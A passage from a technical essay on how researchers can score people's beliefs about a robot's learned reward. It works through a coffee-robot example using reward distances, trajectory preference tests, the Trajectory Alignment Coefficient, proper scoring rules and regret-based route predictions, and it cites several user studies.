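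Missing answers also change the score. The standard sample-based version of EPIC divides by the number of moves it expects, so it effectively counts every missing reward as zero. If Fay doesn't answer the question about staying in the kitchen, her distance over the other three moves becomes 0.35. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the same effect with eight states and random shaping. All the rewards in their test should have had the same canonical values. The standard deviation of one such value was 0 when every move had a reward, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were. SRRD's value varied less, but it also needs ratings for most of the moves the robot can make.

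Researchers usually fill gaps by fitting a model to the ratings a person does give, and then compare the model with the robot's reward. The model's form can introduce errors. If the researcher assumes that reward depends only on the room the robot enters, the best fit to a perfect set of answers gives half a point for entering or staying in the kitchen. This model's EPIC distance from the robot's reward is 0.53, worse than Fay's score with the truncated scale.

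Gleave and colleagues describe a way to account for this error, though they proposed it for replacing a true reward that is hard to evaluate with a fitted one that is easier. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the fitted model is within ε of the person's belief, their distances from the robot's reward differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, a visitor whose model scores 0.15 could have a belief anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 away from the robot's reward, and for one whose model scores 0.30 the range is 0.20 to 0.40. These ranges overlap, so the researcher couldn't say for certain which visitor understands the robot better. The researcher also can't measure ε directly, because that would require the person's complete belief. The researcher can hold back some ratings and check how well the model predicts them, but this tests the model only on the kinds of move that the person rated.

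A researcher could also infer the function from routes that the person thinks the robot would take, but the limits on learning from demonstrations apply here too. Even perfect demonstrations can fit rewards that are a positive STARC distance apart. If the researcher's choice model is correct, noisy demonstrations fit only rewards at distance 0 from the one the person has in mind.

It may be unfair to expect someone who has only watched the robot to know its whole reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who infers the reward of an agent that is still learning how to collect it. They assume only that the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict the best action well by guessing whatever the agent did last. But for every method of inferring the size of the rewards,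 there is some agent for which the error does not shrink towards zero. Under a stronger assumption, that the agent chooses noisily and its estimates approach the true reward, the observer can recover the rewards by counting actions, once their total is fixed. The researchers had in mind a machine observing a person, but the limit also applies to a person watching a robot.

The papers that introduced EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD did not use these distances to score people's beliefs about a robot. Gleave and colleagues trained their reward models on labels that a program generated from the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues used random and hand-written rewards. The user studies described so far collected weights, rankings, ratings of a robot's knowledge, choices or demonstrations, but not a reward covering every transition, though a study outside this literature may have collected one. Until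 someone tests the method on people, nobody knows how consistently they would rate single transitions, or how much of the measured distance would come from the questionnaire rather than from their beliefs.

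## Scoring the preferences a reward implies

It is easier to say which of two trips a robot would rate higher than to put a number on every move it might make. Preference scoring takes advantage of this. The researcher shows a person two trajectories, asks which one the robot's learned reward rates higher, and checks the answer against the two returns. The score is the share of correct answers. Sanneman and Shah, whose version may show more than two trajectories at a time, write it as

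PE = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|,

where PE stands for preference elicitation, q_H is the set of the person's answers and q_R is the set of correct ones.

The coffee robot's four routes make six pairs. Ana and Dee order all six correctly. Ben and Cleo get five each, since Ben reverses A and B and Cleo reverses C and D. Dee had the lowest cosine of the four but now ties with Ana for first, and Ana's doubled weights no longer affect her score. This method doesn't require anyone to name a feature, and changing metres to centimetres doesn't affect the scores.

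However, a correct answer doesn't reveal much about the weights. Route A avoids 2 metres near a person, but it is 3 metres longer than B and crosses 4 metres of rug. Under the robot's weights, the extra distance and rug lose 5 points, so A is better whenever a metre near a person loses more than 2.5 points. Ben's estimate of 2.4 narrowly fails, but a visitor who reported either 2.6 or 100 would pass.

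### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a more refined way to count agreement. They wanted to help engineers see how well a candidate reward matches what a person wants. The person ranks some trajectories, the candidate reward ranks the same trajectories by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the two rankings with a statistic from 1945, Kendall's tau-b:

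σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Without ties, the score equals twice the share of correct pairs minus 1. Ben and Cleo score (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and someone who flips a coin for every pair averages 0. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 points for safe driving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably reverse those two and agree with the reward on the other five pairs, so this reward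 also scores 0.67.

The formula also covers ties. If Ben said the robot rates A and B equally and got the other five pairs right, he would score 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91, between the 0.67 for a wrong answer and the 1 for a right one. A researcher who uses the share of correct answers instead has to decide whether "equal" earns nothing, earns half a mark or isn't allowed.

Suppose there is also a 12-metre route F that avoids both people and the rug, so the robot rates it equal to A. A visitor who gets all ten pairs among the five routes right, including the tie, scores 1. A visitor who wrongly puts A above F but gets the other pairs right scores 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95. But someone who believes the reward is zero everywhere ties every pair, and the formula gives 0/0, so the researcher has to set that person's score by hand.

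Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Potential shaping, whose effect on a return depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, doesn't change it either if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same place. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end. They also prove that if the starting places differ, some shaping term can reverse the order of a pair.

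They define the coefficient for probability distributions over trajectories as well as for single trajectories. This matters for Eli, who believes the robot is penalised 5 points for each spill instead of for crossing the rug. If the researcher describes route A as having a 10% chance of a spill on each metre of rug, Eli gets every pair right. If the researcher shows him a video of A in which the coffee happens to spill once, the reward he believes in gives that trip −15 and route B −13, so he gets one pair wrong.

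### From a person's wishes to a person's beliefs

The formula treats the two rankings symmetrically, so a researcher can replace a person's wishes with their beliefs about the robot without changing the arithmetic. A low score then means something different. Muslimani and colleagues treat the person as right by definition, so a low score is a reason to change the reward. In a test of beliefs, the learned reward is right by definition, and a low score means the person's beliefs are inaccurate. The coefficient's main practical advantage is that engineers can use it without a ground-truth reward. A researcher scoring beliefs loses that advantage, because they need the robot's reward to work out the correct answers.

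Test takers may also rank trajectories by their own wishes, so the researcher has to keep reminding them to give the ranking they believe the robot's reward implies. If they compare one pair at a time, they may contradict themselves, for instance by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's ranking has no such cycles.

The 2025 study tested whether the coefficient helps people with experience of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) choose reward functions. Its 11 participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a program that had to find food and water on a small grid. They were given a ranking of 12 trajectories that supposedly came from an expert, though the researchers had generated it from the task's own performance measure. Participants who saw only the reward functions picked the one that trained better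 programs 65% of the time. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they did so 93% of the time. Nearly all said the coefficient improved their understanding of the reward functions, but the researchers did not test that understanding separately.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) followed up with a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander so that it landed as an expert preferred. The expert, one of the researchers, had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. Programs trained on the final weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not (p = 0.042). Both groups could see the return of every clip, so the people without the coefficient could have counted for themselves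 how often the returns matched the expert's preferences. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both studies concern people who are trying to change a reward, so using the coefficient to test beliefs about a reward would require separate evidence that a high value reflects understanding.

### Clips instead of whole trips

Researchers who train robots on preferences often show people short clips, and this makes a difference for Dee. In clip X, the robot moves 2 metres towards the table, 1 of them on the rug. In clip Y, it moves 2 metres without getting closer to the table or touching the rug.

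| Clip | Metres travelled | Metres of progress | Metres on the rug | Robot's return | Dee's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Clip Y scores higher under the robot's reward and clip X scores higher under Dee's, although the two rewards agree on every full route. Dee's bonus cancels when two full routes are compared, but it doesn't cancel here because clip X includes 2 metres of progress and clip Y includes none.

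Starting both clips at the same spot is not enough to prevent this, because the potential of the place where a clip ends stays in the sum. It is enough in the theorem of Muslimani and colleagues, where trips never end. If the researcher doesn't know which potential a person has in mind, the two clips in a pair must share both their start and their end. With discounting, they must also take the same number of steps. Two routes around the sofa, between the same two spots, would meet the first condition.

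Clips can also hide serious mistakes. Suppose a visitor called Hal has two of the three weights right but thinks the robot gains a point for each metre it travels, when it actually loses one. His return for any 2-metre clip is exactly 4 points higher than the robot's, so he ranks every pair of these clips correctly. On full routes, his weights give D the highest return, 20 points, and he gets only three of the six pairs right. On a test made up of 2-metre clips, Dee would lose marks and Hal would get full marks, although Dee can predict the robot's route and Hal expects it to take the longest one.

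Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that two rewards differing by a constant at every step give the same preferences between clips of equal length. But when trips can vary in length, the constant can change which policy is best. In their example, a program loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal. If it gained a point instead, it would do best by avoiding the goal. Showing some pairs of unequal length would expose Hal.

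### What people compare when they watch a clip

Scoring a clip by the sum of its rewards assumes that people also judge clips that way. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and suggest that people often judge how good the robot's decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which in a world without chance is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the best return available from a place onwards.

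Suppose clips X and Y both begin 5 metres from the table, with clear floor beside the rug. The best return from there is −5. Clip X loses 2.5 points and ends 3 metres from the table, so its regret is (2.5 + 3) − 5 = 0.5. Clip Y loses 2 points and ends 5 metres from the table, so its regret is (2 + 5) − 5 = 2. The robot's reward therefore implies a preference for Y if the clips are compared by partial return, and for X if they are compared by regret. A visitor who knows all three weights exactly, but thinks the question asks which clip shows better driving, would choose X and be marked wrong.

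Judging by regret also solves Dee's problem. Her reward gives the same two regrets, 0.5 and 2, because her bonus lowers the value of the place where a clip ends by as much as it raises the clip's return. Whether her answer is correct therefore depends on which reading of the question the researcher intended. The readings agree for two trips that start in the same place and run to completion with no randomness, which is a reason to show whole routes.

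Knox and colleagues tested which reading fits people better, using participants who knew the reward. They learned to drive a delivery van on a grid, with rewards shown in dollars: $50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep, and smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. They then compared pairs of clips. The 1,812 answers from 50 people depended on where the clips started and ended as well as on their partial returns.

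The regret model predicted the answers better than the partial-return model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin flip would score 0.69. The regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 0.57, the partial-return model 0.54 and the coin 0.50. Even the regret model predicts individual answers poorly, so a researcher who scores people's answers about clips against either model will mark down some people who know the reward.

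The researchers also removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This makes sense for studying how people who understand a reward choose between clips, but a test of beliefs should keep the excluded participants because it measures misunderstanding.

A researcher can tell people which reading to use. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the participants again knew the reward, and the researchers tried three ways of steering their answers:

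- Showing each clip's partial return or regret on the screen moved answers towards the displayed quantity (p < 0.01 for both).
- Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked for both, with 10 people in each group. When the researchers then moved people to a new game, the training in partial return carried over, but the training in regret did not.
- Changing the question had a smaller effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" brought answers closer to partial return (p < 0.05), but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

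The first method can't be used to test beliefs, because the numbers it displays are the answers. Training can be used if the practice task has a different reward from the robot's. Rewording the question is easy, but it can have the opposite of the intended effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worded one question to make people judge outcomes, but it significantly shifted their answers towards judging decisions.

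Even when the question is clear, some errors come from misapplying a belief rather than from holding a wrong one. Two studies of reward learning suggest how to measure these errors. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) trained people to read reward functions for how tasty mushrooms are, then to use those functions to compare mushrooms. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gave each person five known rewards and collected five comparisons for each. A researcher testing beliefs about a robot could add a similar group and show them the robot's weights. If that group got 90% of the pairs right, an onlooker who got 88% would probably understand the robot about as well as the test can show.

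### Which pairs to ask about

The choice of pairs can raise or lower everyone's score. The table adds the uninformed report (−1, −1, −1).

| Pairs | Gap in the robot's return | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dee | (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | 5 to 8 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| A–B, C–D | 1 to 2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| All six | 1 to 8 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 4/6 |

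If the researcher picks only the four pairs with large gaps, all four respondents score 100%. If the researcher picks only the two close pairs, Ben and Cleo drop to 50%, no better than guessing. Both selections are honest, since pairs with large gaps show whether people can predict the robot's strong preferences, and close pairs show how precisely they know the weights.

Sanneman and Shah planned to choose questions by maximum information gain, which favours pairs whose answers reveal the most about a person's weights. This is an efficient way to learn what someone believes, but it tends to leave out obvious pairs, so the share of correct answers would understate how well the person could predict the robot on ordinary trips.

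Choosing pairs separately for each person makes the scores still harder to compare. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues asked each user-study participant 10 comparison questions per task and recalculated the robot's estimate after every answer, so later questions depended on earlier answers. That suits a robot learning from one person at a time, but if a researcher chose test questions this way, two visitors with the same score might have faced pairs of very different difficulty. Habibian and colleagues say that questions chosen to be informative can seem arbitrary and misleading to the people watching. Someone puzzled by a strange pair may start guessing at the researcher's purpose.

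A fixed and varied set avoids both problems. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour, and warn that a set from one corner of the environment can miss mistakes elsewhere. In their food-and-water grid, the coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. But the grid has only 16 squares and its reward depends only on whether the program is hungry or thirsty, so a home robot would probably need more trajectories.

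Guessing is also more likely to produce a good score when there are few trajectories. Four routes give six pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Of the 24 ways to rank four routes, four get at least five pairs right, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching or beating Ben and Cleo. The coefficient of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.49 with four trajectories and 0.22 with 12.

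The guessing level also depends on how many options each question offers, at 50% for pairs and 25% for a choice among four. Sanneman and Shah propose adding the share of correct answers to their other scores with equal weight, without subtracting the guessing level. Someone who guesses on every pair would gain half a point on average. Even 50% may be too low a baseline, since the uninformed report (−1, −1, −1) gets four of the six pairs right.

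People may also decline to answer. Knox and colleagues let participants say that two clips were the same or that they couldn't tell, and left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis. In a test of beliefs, someone who answers "the same" is making a claim about the robot, which can be right or wrong, while someone who answers "can't tell" is admitting they don't know. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient works on incomplete rankings and skips the missing pairs. A visitor who answered only the five pairs she was sure of, and got them right, would score 1, the same as Dee, who got six right.

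### Asking for probabilities

The share of correct pairs counts Ben's mistake and Cleo's equally. But Ben's weights put A and B only 0.2 points apart, while Cleo's put C and D 10 points apart, in the wrong order. The researcher can detect this difference by asking how likely the robot is to choose each trajectory.

This requires treating the robot as noisily rational. With β = 1, it picks A over B with probability 0.73, while Ana's weights imply 0.88. The scale of the weights now matters, so Ana is wrong even though she ranked every pair correctly.

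To score her answer, the researcher needs a rule that doesn't tempt people to report something other than what they believe. The Brier score does this. If a person gives A a probability of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the robot picks A and q² when it picks B. If the robot really picks A with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from the robot's randomness, and nobody can avoid it. The second is smallest when q = p, so people do best on average by stating the probability they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For Ana, the second term is (0.88 − 0.73)², or about 0.022. The researcher can calculate it from the robot's reward without waiting for the robot to choose.

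| Respondent | Correct pairs | Coefficient | Avoidable penalty, A–B | Average avoidable penalty, six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6/6 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Ben | 5/6 | 0.67 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Cleo | 5/6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Dee | 6/6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cleo's average penalty is more than nine times Ben's, although they got the same number of pairs right. Most of her penalty comes from the pair C and D. The robot picks C with a probability of 0.88, but Cleo's weights give that choice a probability near zero. She has no penalty on A and B, because her two errors happen to cancel and leave the gap between them at exactly 1 point. Scoring a single pair can therefore be as misleading with probabilities as with plain choices.

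The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, and Knox and colleagues used it as their loss. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Cleo's avoidable penalty on C and D alone would be about 8.4, while the Brier penalty for any answer is at most 1. Under the logarithmic rule, one wrong answer near 0% or 100% can dominate a person's total, so the Brier score is safer when people answer only a few questions.

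Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the researcher scores people by the probability they placed on the option the robot picked. Someone who correctly says 0.73 scores 0.61 on average, while someone who says 1 scores 0.73. Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of the coefficient, has the same problem. Muslimani and colleagues built it for training rewards. It replaces each pair's plus or minus 1 with the hyperbolic tangent of α times the gap in return, where α sets how sharply the value changes. With α = 1, the robot's own weights score 0.95 over the six pairs and Ana's score 0.99, because larger gaps always score higher when the order is right. This is harmless in training, where the aim is to get the order right, but it would reward people for exaggerating.

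The more basic doubt is whether the robot's choices are random at all. A robot that always takes its best route picks A over B every time. Scored against that behaviour, Ana's 0.88 gets a Brier penalty of 0.014, while the 0.73 of someone who knows the weights exactly gets 0.072. The 0.73 is correct only if the robot chooses with that much randomness, or if the researcher has told people to assume it does.

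Even then, Ana may understand the robot's priorities and have misjudged only β. Knox and colleagues fitted a scaling factor to each model so that scale would not affect their comparisons. A researcher could do the same for each person, and Ana's penalties would all fall to zero. But with six answers, the fitted factor may cancel part of a real mistake, as it would for anyone whose errors happen to make most gaps too large.

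The researcher can avoid the noise model by asking instead how sure the person is that the robot rates A higher than B. The robot does rate A higher, so a visitor who knows the weights should say 100%, however small the gap. The reward's scale again doesn't matter, and the Brier score evaluates the person's confidence in their belief. If Ben were 55% sure that the robot rates B higher, his penalty would be 0.30, and if he were 95% sure, it would be 0.90. Researchers would need to word the two questions carefully, because "73%" is the right answer to one and a sign of doubt in the other.

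## Scoring the behaviour a reward produces

Someone who shares a room with a robot mostly needs to know which route it will take, not how it would rank routes it never takes. A researcher can test that knowledge by asking the person to draw the route she thinks the robot's learned reward favours, or pick it from a set, and then scoring her answer with that reward. Sanneman and Shah call this test "best demonstration".

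### Exact match and regret

The simplest rule, exact match, gives one mark for naming the robot's best route and none for naming any other. Ana, Cleo and Dee name route A and get the mark. Ben's weights favour B, so he names B and gets nothing. He would also have got nothing for naming D, although the robot's reward puts D far below B.

Regret separates these two mistakes. It is the return lost, under the robot's reward R, by taking the person's route ξ_H instead of the best route ξ*:

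regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H).

Regret is 1 for route B, 6 for C and 8 for D. It also suits freehand drawings. Nobody draws a route that matches the robot's to the centimetre, so exact match needs a tolerance or a grid of squares, whereas a line that strays by 10 centimetres usually loses almost no return.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) showed people a simulated robot's routes, asked them to predict its routes through new grids, and marked each answer as optimal or not. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used regret in a similar test with 204 people. Those who had only watched a fixed set of demonstrations had an average regret of 0.42. Those who were also tested during the lesson, and received extra instruction after mistakes, averaged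 0.24 (p = 0.027). But the groups' own ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly.

Regret is measured in points of reward, which makes these averages hard to interpret. The researchers scale the weights to length one, which means each extra step in their delivery task loses 0.21 points. If they scored the answers on the same scale, the average regret of 0.18 in that task equals the loss from a little less than one extra step per test.

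The two rules can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 30 people to predict the routes of two simulated robots 24 to 36 hours after learning about them. Scores for the two robots differed significantly on regret (p = 0.007) but not on exact match (p = 0.202). Narayan argues that exact match may be too coarse, since a wrong route can still reflect much of what a person knows. But regret was measured in each robot's own reward points, so part of the difference may come from differences in reward scale.

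Regret also measures a mistake by how much reward it would lose the robot, which may not be what matters to the person. Routes A and B are one point apart, but B runs close to someone for 2 metres and A doesn't. A person who expects one and gets the other may be standing in the wrong place. Narayan notes that robots in shared assembly work often stop when someone enters their workspace, and that people who can anticipate the robot cause fewer stops. A researcher studying such settings would do better to use exact match, or the physical distance between the predicted and actual routes.

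### Turning regret into a score

Sanneman and Shah wanted to add the result to their other scores, which run from 0 to 1. They divided the regret by the best return and subtracted the result from 1:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*).

This simplifies to R(ξ_H) / R(ξ*). Ben scores −13/−12 = 1.08, which is higher than the 1 a correct answer gets, and anyone who names route D scores 1.67. When every return is negative, worse routes get higher scores.

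Positive returns don't fully solve the problem. Suppose the robot also earned 20 points for each delivery. Its choices wouldn't change, because every route ends in a delivery, but the returns would become 8, 7, 2 and 0, and Ben's score would fall to 0.875. With 100 points per delivery he would score 0.99, and with 12 the best return would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

In 2023, Sanneman and colleagues divided instead by the gap between the best return and the return of the worst trajectory, ξ⁻:

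BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)).

A constant added to every return now cancels in both differences, and the scale of the reward cancels in the division. Ben scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 whatever reward the robot gets for a delivery.

| Route named | Robot's return | Exact match | 2021 score | 2021 score with 20 points per delivery | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
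| B | −13 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| C | −18 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | −20 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of random picks | | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The last two columns agree only because a bonus of 20 points happens to bring the worst return to zero.

Random picks average about 0.53 on the 2023 score and 25% on exact match, so a group averaging 0.5 on the 2023 score has done slightly worse than guessing. Even 0.875 is not impressive, because the uninformed report (−1, −1, −1) also favours route B. A researcher can correct for guessing by subtracting 0.53 from the score and dividing by 0.47, which lowers Ben's score to 0.73. But if people draw their own routes, the researcher must first define a random drawing. A more useful comparison may be the route a newcomer would expect, such as the straight line, which scores 0.25 here.

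The 2023 score also depends on which route counts as the worst. If the researcher included a 60-metre tour of the flat, Ben's score would rise to 0.98 and the score for the straight line would rise from 0.25 to 0.875, even though nobody had changed their answer. Sanneman and colleagues assume a task of limited length, for which a worst trajectory exists. A robot that could circle the room forever would have no worst return.

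### Ties

The 12-metre route F from the preference test ties with A at −12. If the researcher stores A as the only correct answer, a person who names F gets no mark, though her regret is zero. Such ties are common on grids. A robot that must go two squares right and two squares up has six equally short paths, so someone who knew its reward perfectly would have a one in six chance of drawing the stored path. Lee and colleagues (2022) scored people on whether their path was optimal, so any of the six would count.

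The robot may always break the tie the same way. Someone who has noticed that it always takes A rather than F knows something true about the robot, but not about its reward. A study of beliefs about the reward should accept both routes as correct.

A weak planner causes a related problem. The coffee robot's planner gets stuck behind the sofa, so the robot takes B although its reward ranks A higher. If the researcher measures regret from B, a person who names A gets a regret of −1 and a score of 1.14, even with the 2023 formula. Regret has to be measured from the true best route. To test whether people can predict what the robot does with its current planner, a researcher should compare their answers with the route it takes.

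### The rewards that would produce the robot's route

A researcher who already has people's reported weights doesn't need to ask them for a route. The researcher can check whether the robot's route would be the best under those weights. Lee and colleagues (2022) define the behaviour equivalence class of a demonstration as the set of reward functions under which it is still optimal. With a linear reward, each alternative route adds one inequality. For route A in the living room, the condition is

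w·(φ(A) − φ(other route)) ≥ 0.

The penalty for distance is fixed at 1 per metre, and p and r are the penalties per metre near a person and on the rug. Route A is at least as good as B if p ≥ 1.5 + 2r, and at least as good as D if r ≤ 2.5. The comparison with C adds no further condition unless the rug is rewarded. The robot's own values are p = 3 and r = 0.5. Cleo's values, p = 6 and r = 2, satisfy both inequalities, so she is in the class. Ben's p of 2.4 is again slightly too low to satisfy the first.

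The class is large because it sets no upper limit on p. Lee and colleagues use the class to choose demonstrations that shrink it. In their example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. The robot then goes through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. The coffee robot could give a similar demonstration in a hallway with two routes, one of 6 metres with 2 metres near a person and a clear one of 13 metres. It takes the short route, which scores −12 against −13 for the clear one. This rules out any p above 3.5 and so removes Cleo from the class.

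Checking membership ignores any difference in weights that leaves the route unchanged. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares two ways for a simulated robot to choose the questions it asks to learn a driver's preferences. One way produced weights closer to the driver's, but the resulting paths were no better. In an extended version of the task, both made little progress on the weights, but one found very good paths.

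Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the return lost by acting on an estimated reward at the weak end of their list of measures, because it only requires the best action to be right, and put matching the whole reward at the strong end.

### The direction of the test

The inequalities above use ≥, so a reward is in the class even if the robot's route only ties for first place. This includes the all-zero reward, which Lee and colleagues exclude by requiring weights of length one, but that requirement doesn't exclude other ties. Suppose a visitor called Ivy reports (−1, −2.5, −0.5). Under those weights, routes A and B both score −12. Route A, the robot's route, is still optimal, so her reward is in the class, but she might just as well draw B.

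In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues deal with ties by testing in the other direction. They want to know whether a robot with reward R' is aligned with a human whose reward is R. Writing OPT for the set of all optimal policies under a reward, they count the robot as aligned if

OPT(R') ⊆ OPT(R).

Every behaviour that is optimal under R' must also be optimal under R. To test a belief about a robot, the researcher can use the person's reported reward as R' and the robot's learned reward as R. Someone who believes that the robot cares about nothing now fails, and so does Ivy, because their rewards also make routes other than A optimal. For linear rewards, Brown and colleagues' test amounts to replacing ≥ with >, so that the robot's best choices must be strictly better than all the others.

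The direction also matters when the robot's own reward has a tie. Suppose there is also a route F to the living room, and the robot is indifferent between A and F. A visitor who sets the rug penalty at 1 thinks that F alone is best. She passes Brown and colleagues' test, since F is one of the robot's best routes, but she will be surprised whenever it takes A. Ivy now thinks that A, B and F are equally good. Neither A nor F will surprise her, but if she steered the robot by remote control, she might send it along B. Brown and colleagues' test therefore suits people who will act for the robot, and the reverse test suits people who only need to avoid being surprised. To pass both, a person must believe in a reward with the same set of best policies as the robot's, which is the loosest standard of sameness discussed earlier.

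Brown and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which a policy is ε-value aligned if it loses no more than ε from any starting state. With ε = 1, Ben's choice of B is acceptable from the usual starting point, but he would also have to stay within that limit from every other spot in the room, which can't be checked from the regret of a single drawn route.

A single drawn route also can't show that a person's belief has no ties between routes, because Ivy might rate A and B equally and draw A by luck. Brown and colleagues make the same point about robots: the right action in a state doesn't prove exact alignment, because the robot may act differently there next time. Asking for preferences between trajectories avoids this problem. In a small grid with an island surrounded by water, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that acts rationally on its reward. In the living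 room without F, comparing A with B and A with D would be enough to verify the belief of anyone who thinks that distance and the rug both carry penalties. Ivy would have to answer that the robot rates A and B equally, so she would fail.

### A second room

Suppose the coffee robot also works in a kitchen with only two routes to the table, neither of which passes near anyone. One is 10 metres long, including 4 metres of rug, and the other is 13 metres of bare floor. The robot's reward gives the rug route a return of −12 and the bare route −13, so the robot takes the rug route. Ben's belief about the reward gives the same two returns, so he predicts the route correctly here, although he was wrong in the living room. Cleo was right in the living room, but her belief gives −18 for the rug route and −13 for the bare one, so she wrongly predicts that the robot will avoid the rug.

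| Respondent | Living room: route | Regret | 2023 score | Kitchen: route | Regret | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 0 | 1 | rug | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | B | 1 | 0.875 | rug | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | A | 0 | 1 | bare floor | 1 | 0 |
| Dee | A | 0 | 1 | rug | 0 | 1 |

Ben's error is about people, so it has no effect in a kitchen where no route passes near a person. Cleo exaggerates the penalties for both people and rugs. Her two errors cancel out in the living room, but only the error about rugs has an effect in the kitchen.

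Ben and Cleo are each right once and each lose 1 point in total, but Ben averages 0.94 on the 2023 score and Cleo averages 0.50. The best and worst routes in the kitchen are 1 point apart, so a 1-point loss there gives a score of zero. If the researcher instead divided each person's total regret by the total gap of 9 points and subtracted the result from 1, both would score 0.89.

Any average therefore depends on the rooms in the test. Lee and colleagues (2022) estimated in advance how hard each test grid would be. They assumed only that a person knew which features were good and which were bad, and measured how much the rewards she might believe after the lesson overlapped with the rewards that lead to the correct route. A smaller overlap meant a harder test. People gave an optimal route in 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

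The difficulty of the tests affected which teaching method looked better. Of the 212 people in the analysis, some saw demonstrations chosen by a new method to contradict what a learner would probably expect, and the others saw demonstrations chosen by an older method. The new method's group did worse on easy tests (83% against 90%, p = 0.002) and better on hard tests (44% against 37%, p = 0.048), with no significant difference overall.

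Testing people in many rooms makes the result depend less on any one room. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which concerns machines that infer rewards, reports both the average and the maximum regret over held-out environments, starting points and goals. Over the living room and the kitchen, Ben and Cleo tie on both measures. If the researcher adds the hallway, Cleo makes a second mistake, because she thinks the robot will take the long way round. Her average regret is then 0.67 and Ben's is 0.33, but the maximum is still 1 for both. The maximum is the better measure if one bad surprise would be serious, but it doesn't show how often people are wrong.

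*Value Alignment Verification* proves that, in principle, two test environments are enough to check alignment, to within any chosen ε, across every environment with the same states and the same reward. The proof assumes that the tester can build any environment and ask for the agent's whole optimal policy in it. The researchers suggest that a robot could also test a human this way, but they did not try it. The person would have to work out the best action in every state of an artificial environment without mistakes.

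For a short list of known rooms, the researcher can combine the inequalities instead. The living room, kitchen and hallway together require r ≤ 0.75 and p between 1.5 + 2r and 3.5. If a person's reported weights, scaled so that the distance penalty is 1, fall within those limits, their beliefs imply the right route in all three rooms.

### False beliefs and planning mistakes

Suppose a visitor called Jon knows the robot's weights exactly but doesn't notice the way round the sofa. He never considers route A, so he draws B. His answer, regret and score all match Ben's. This is the failure to plan that Sanneman and Shah warned about. Lee and colleagues (2022) expect it to be most likely when a reward has many features or vague ones, such as aggressiveness in driving.

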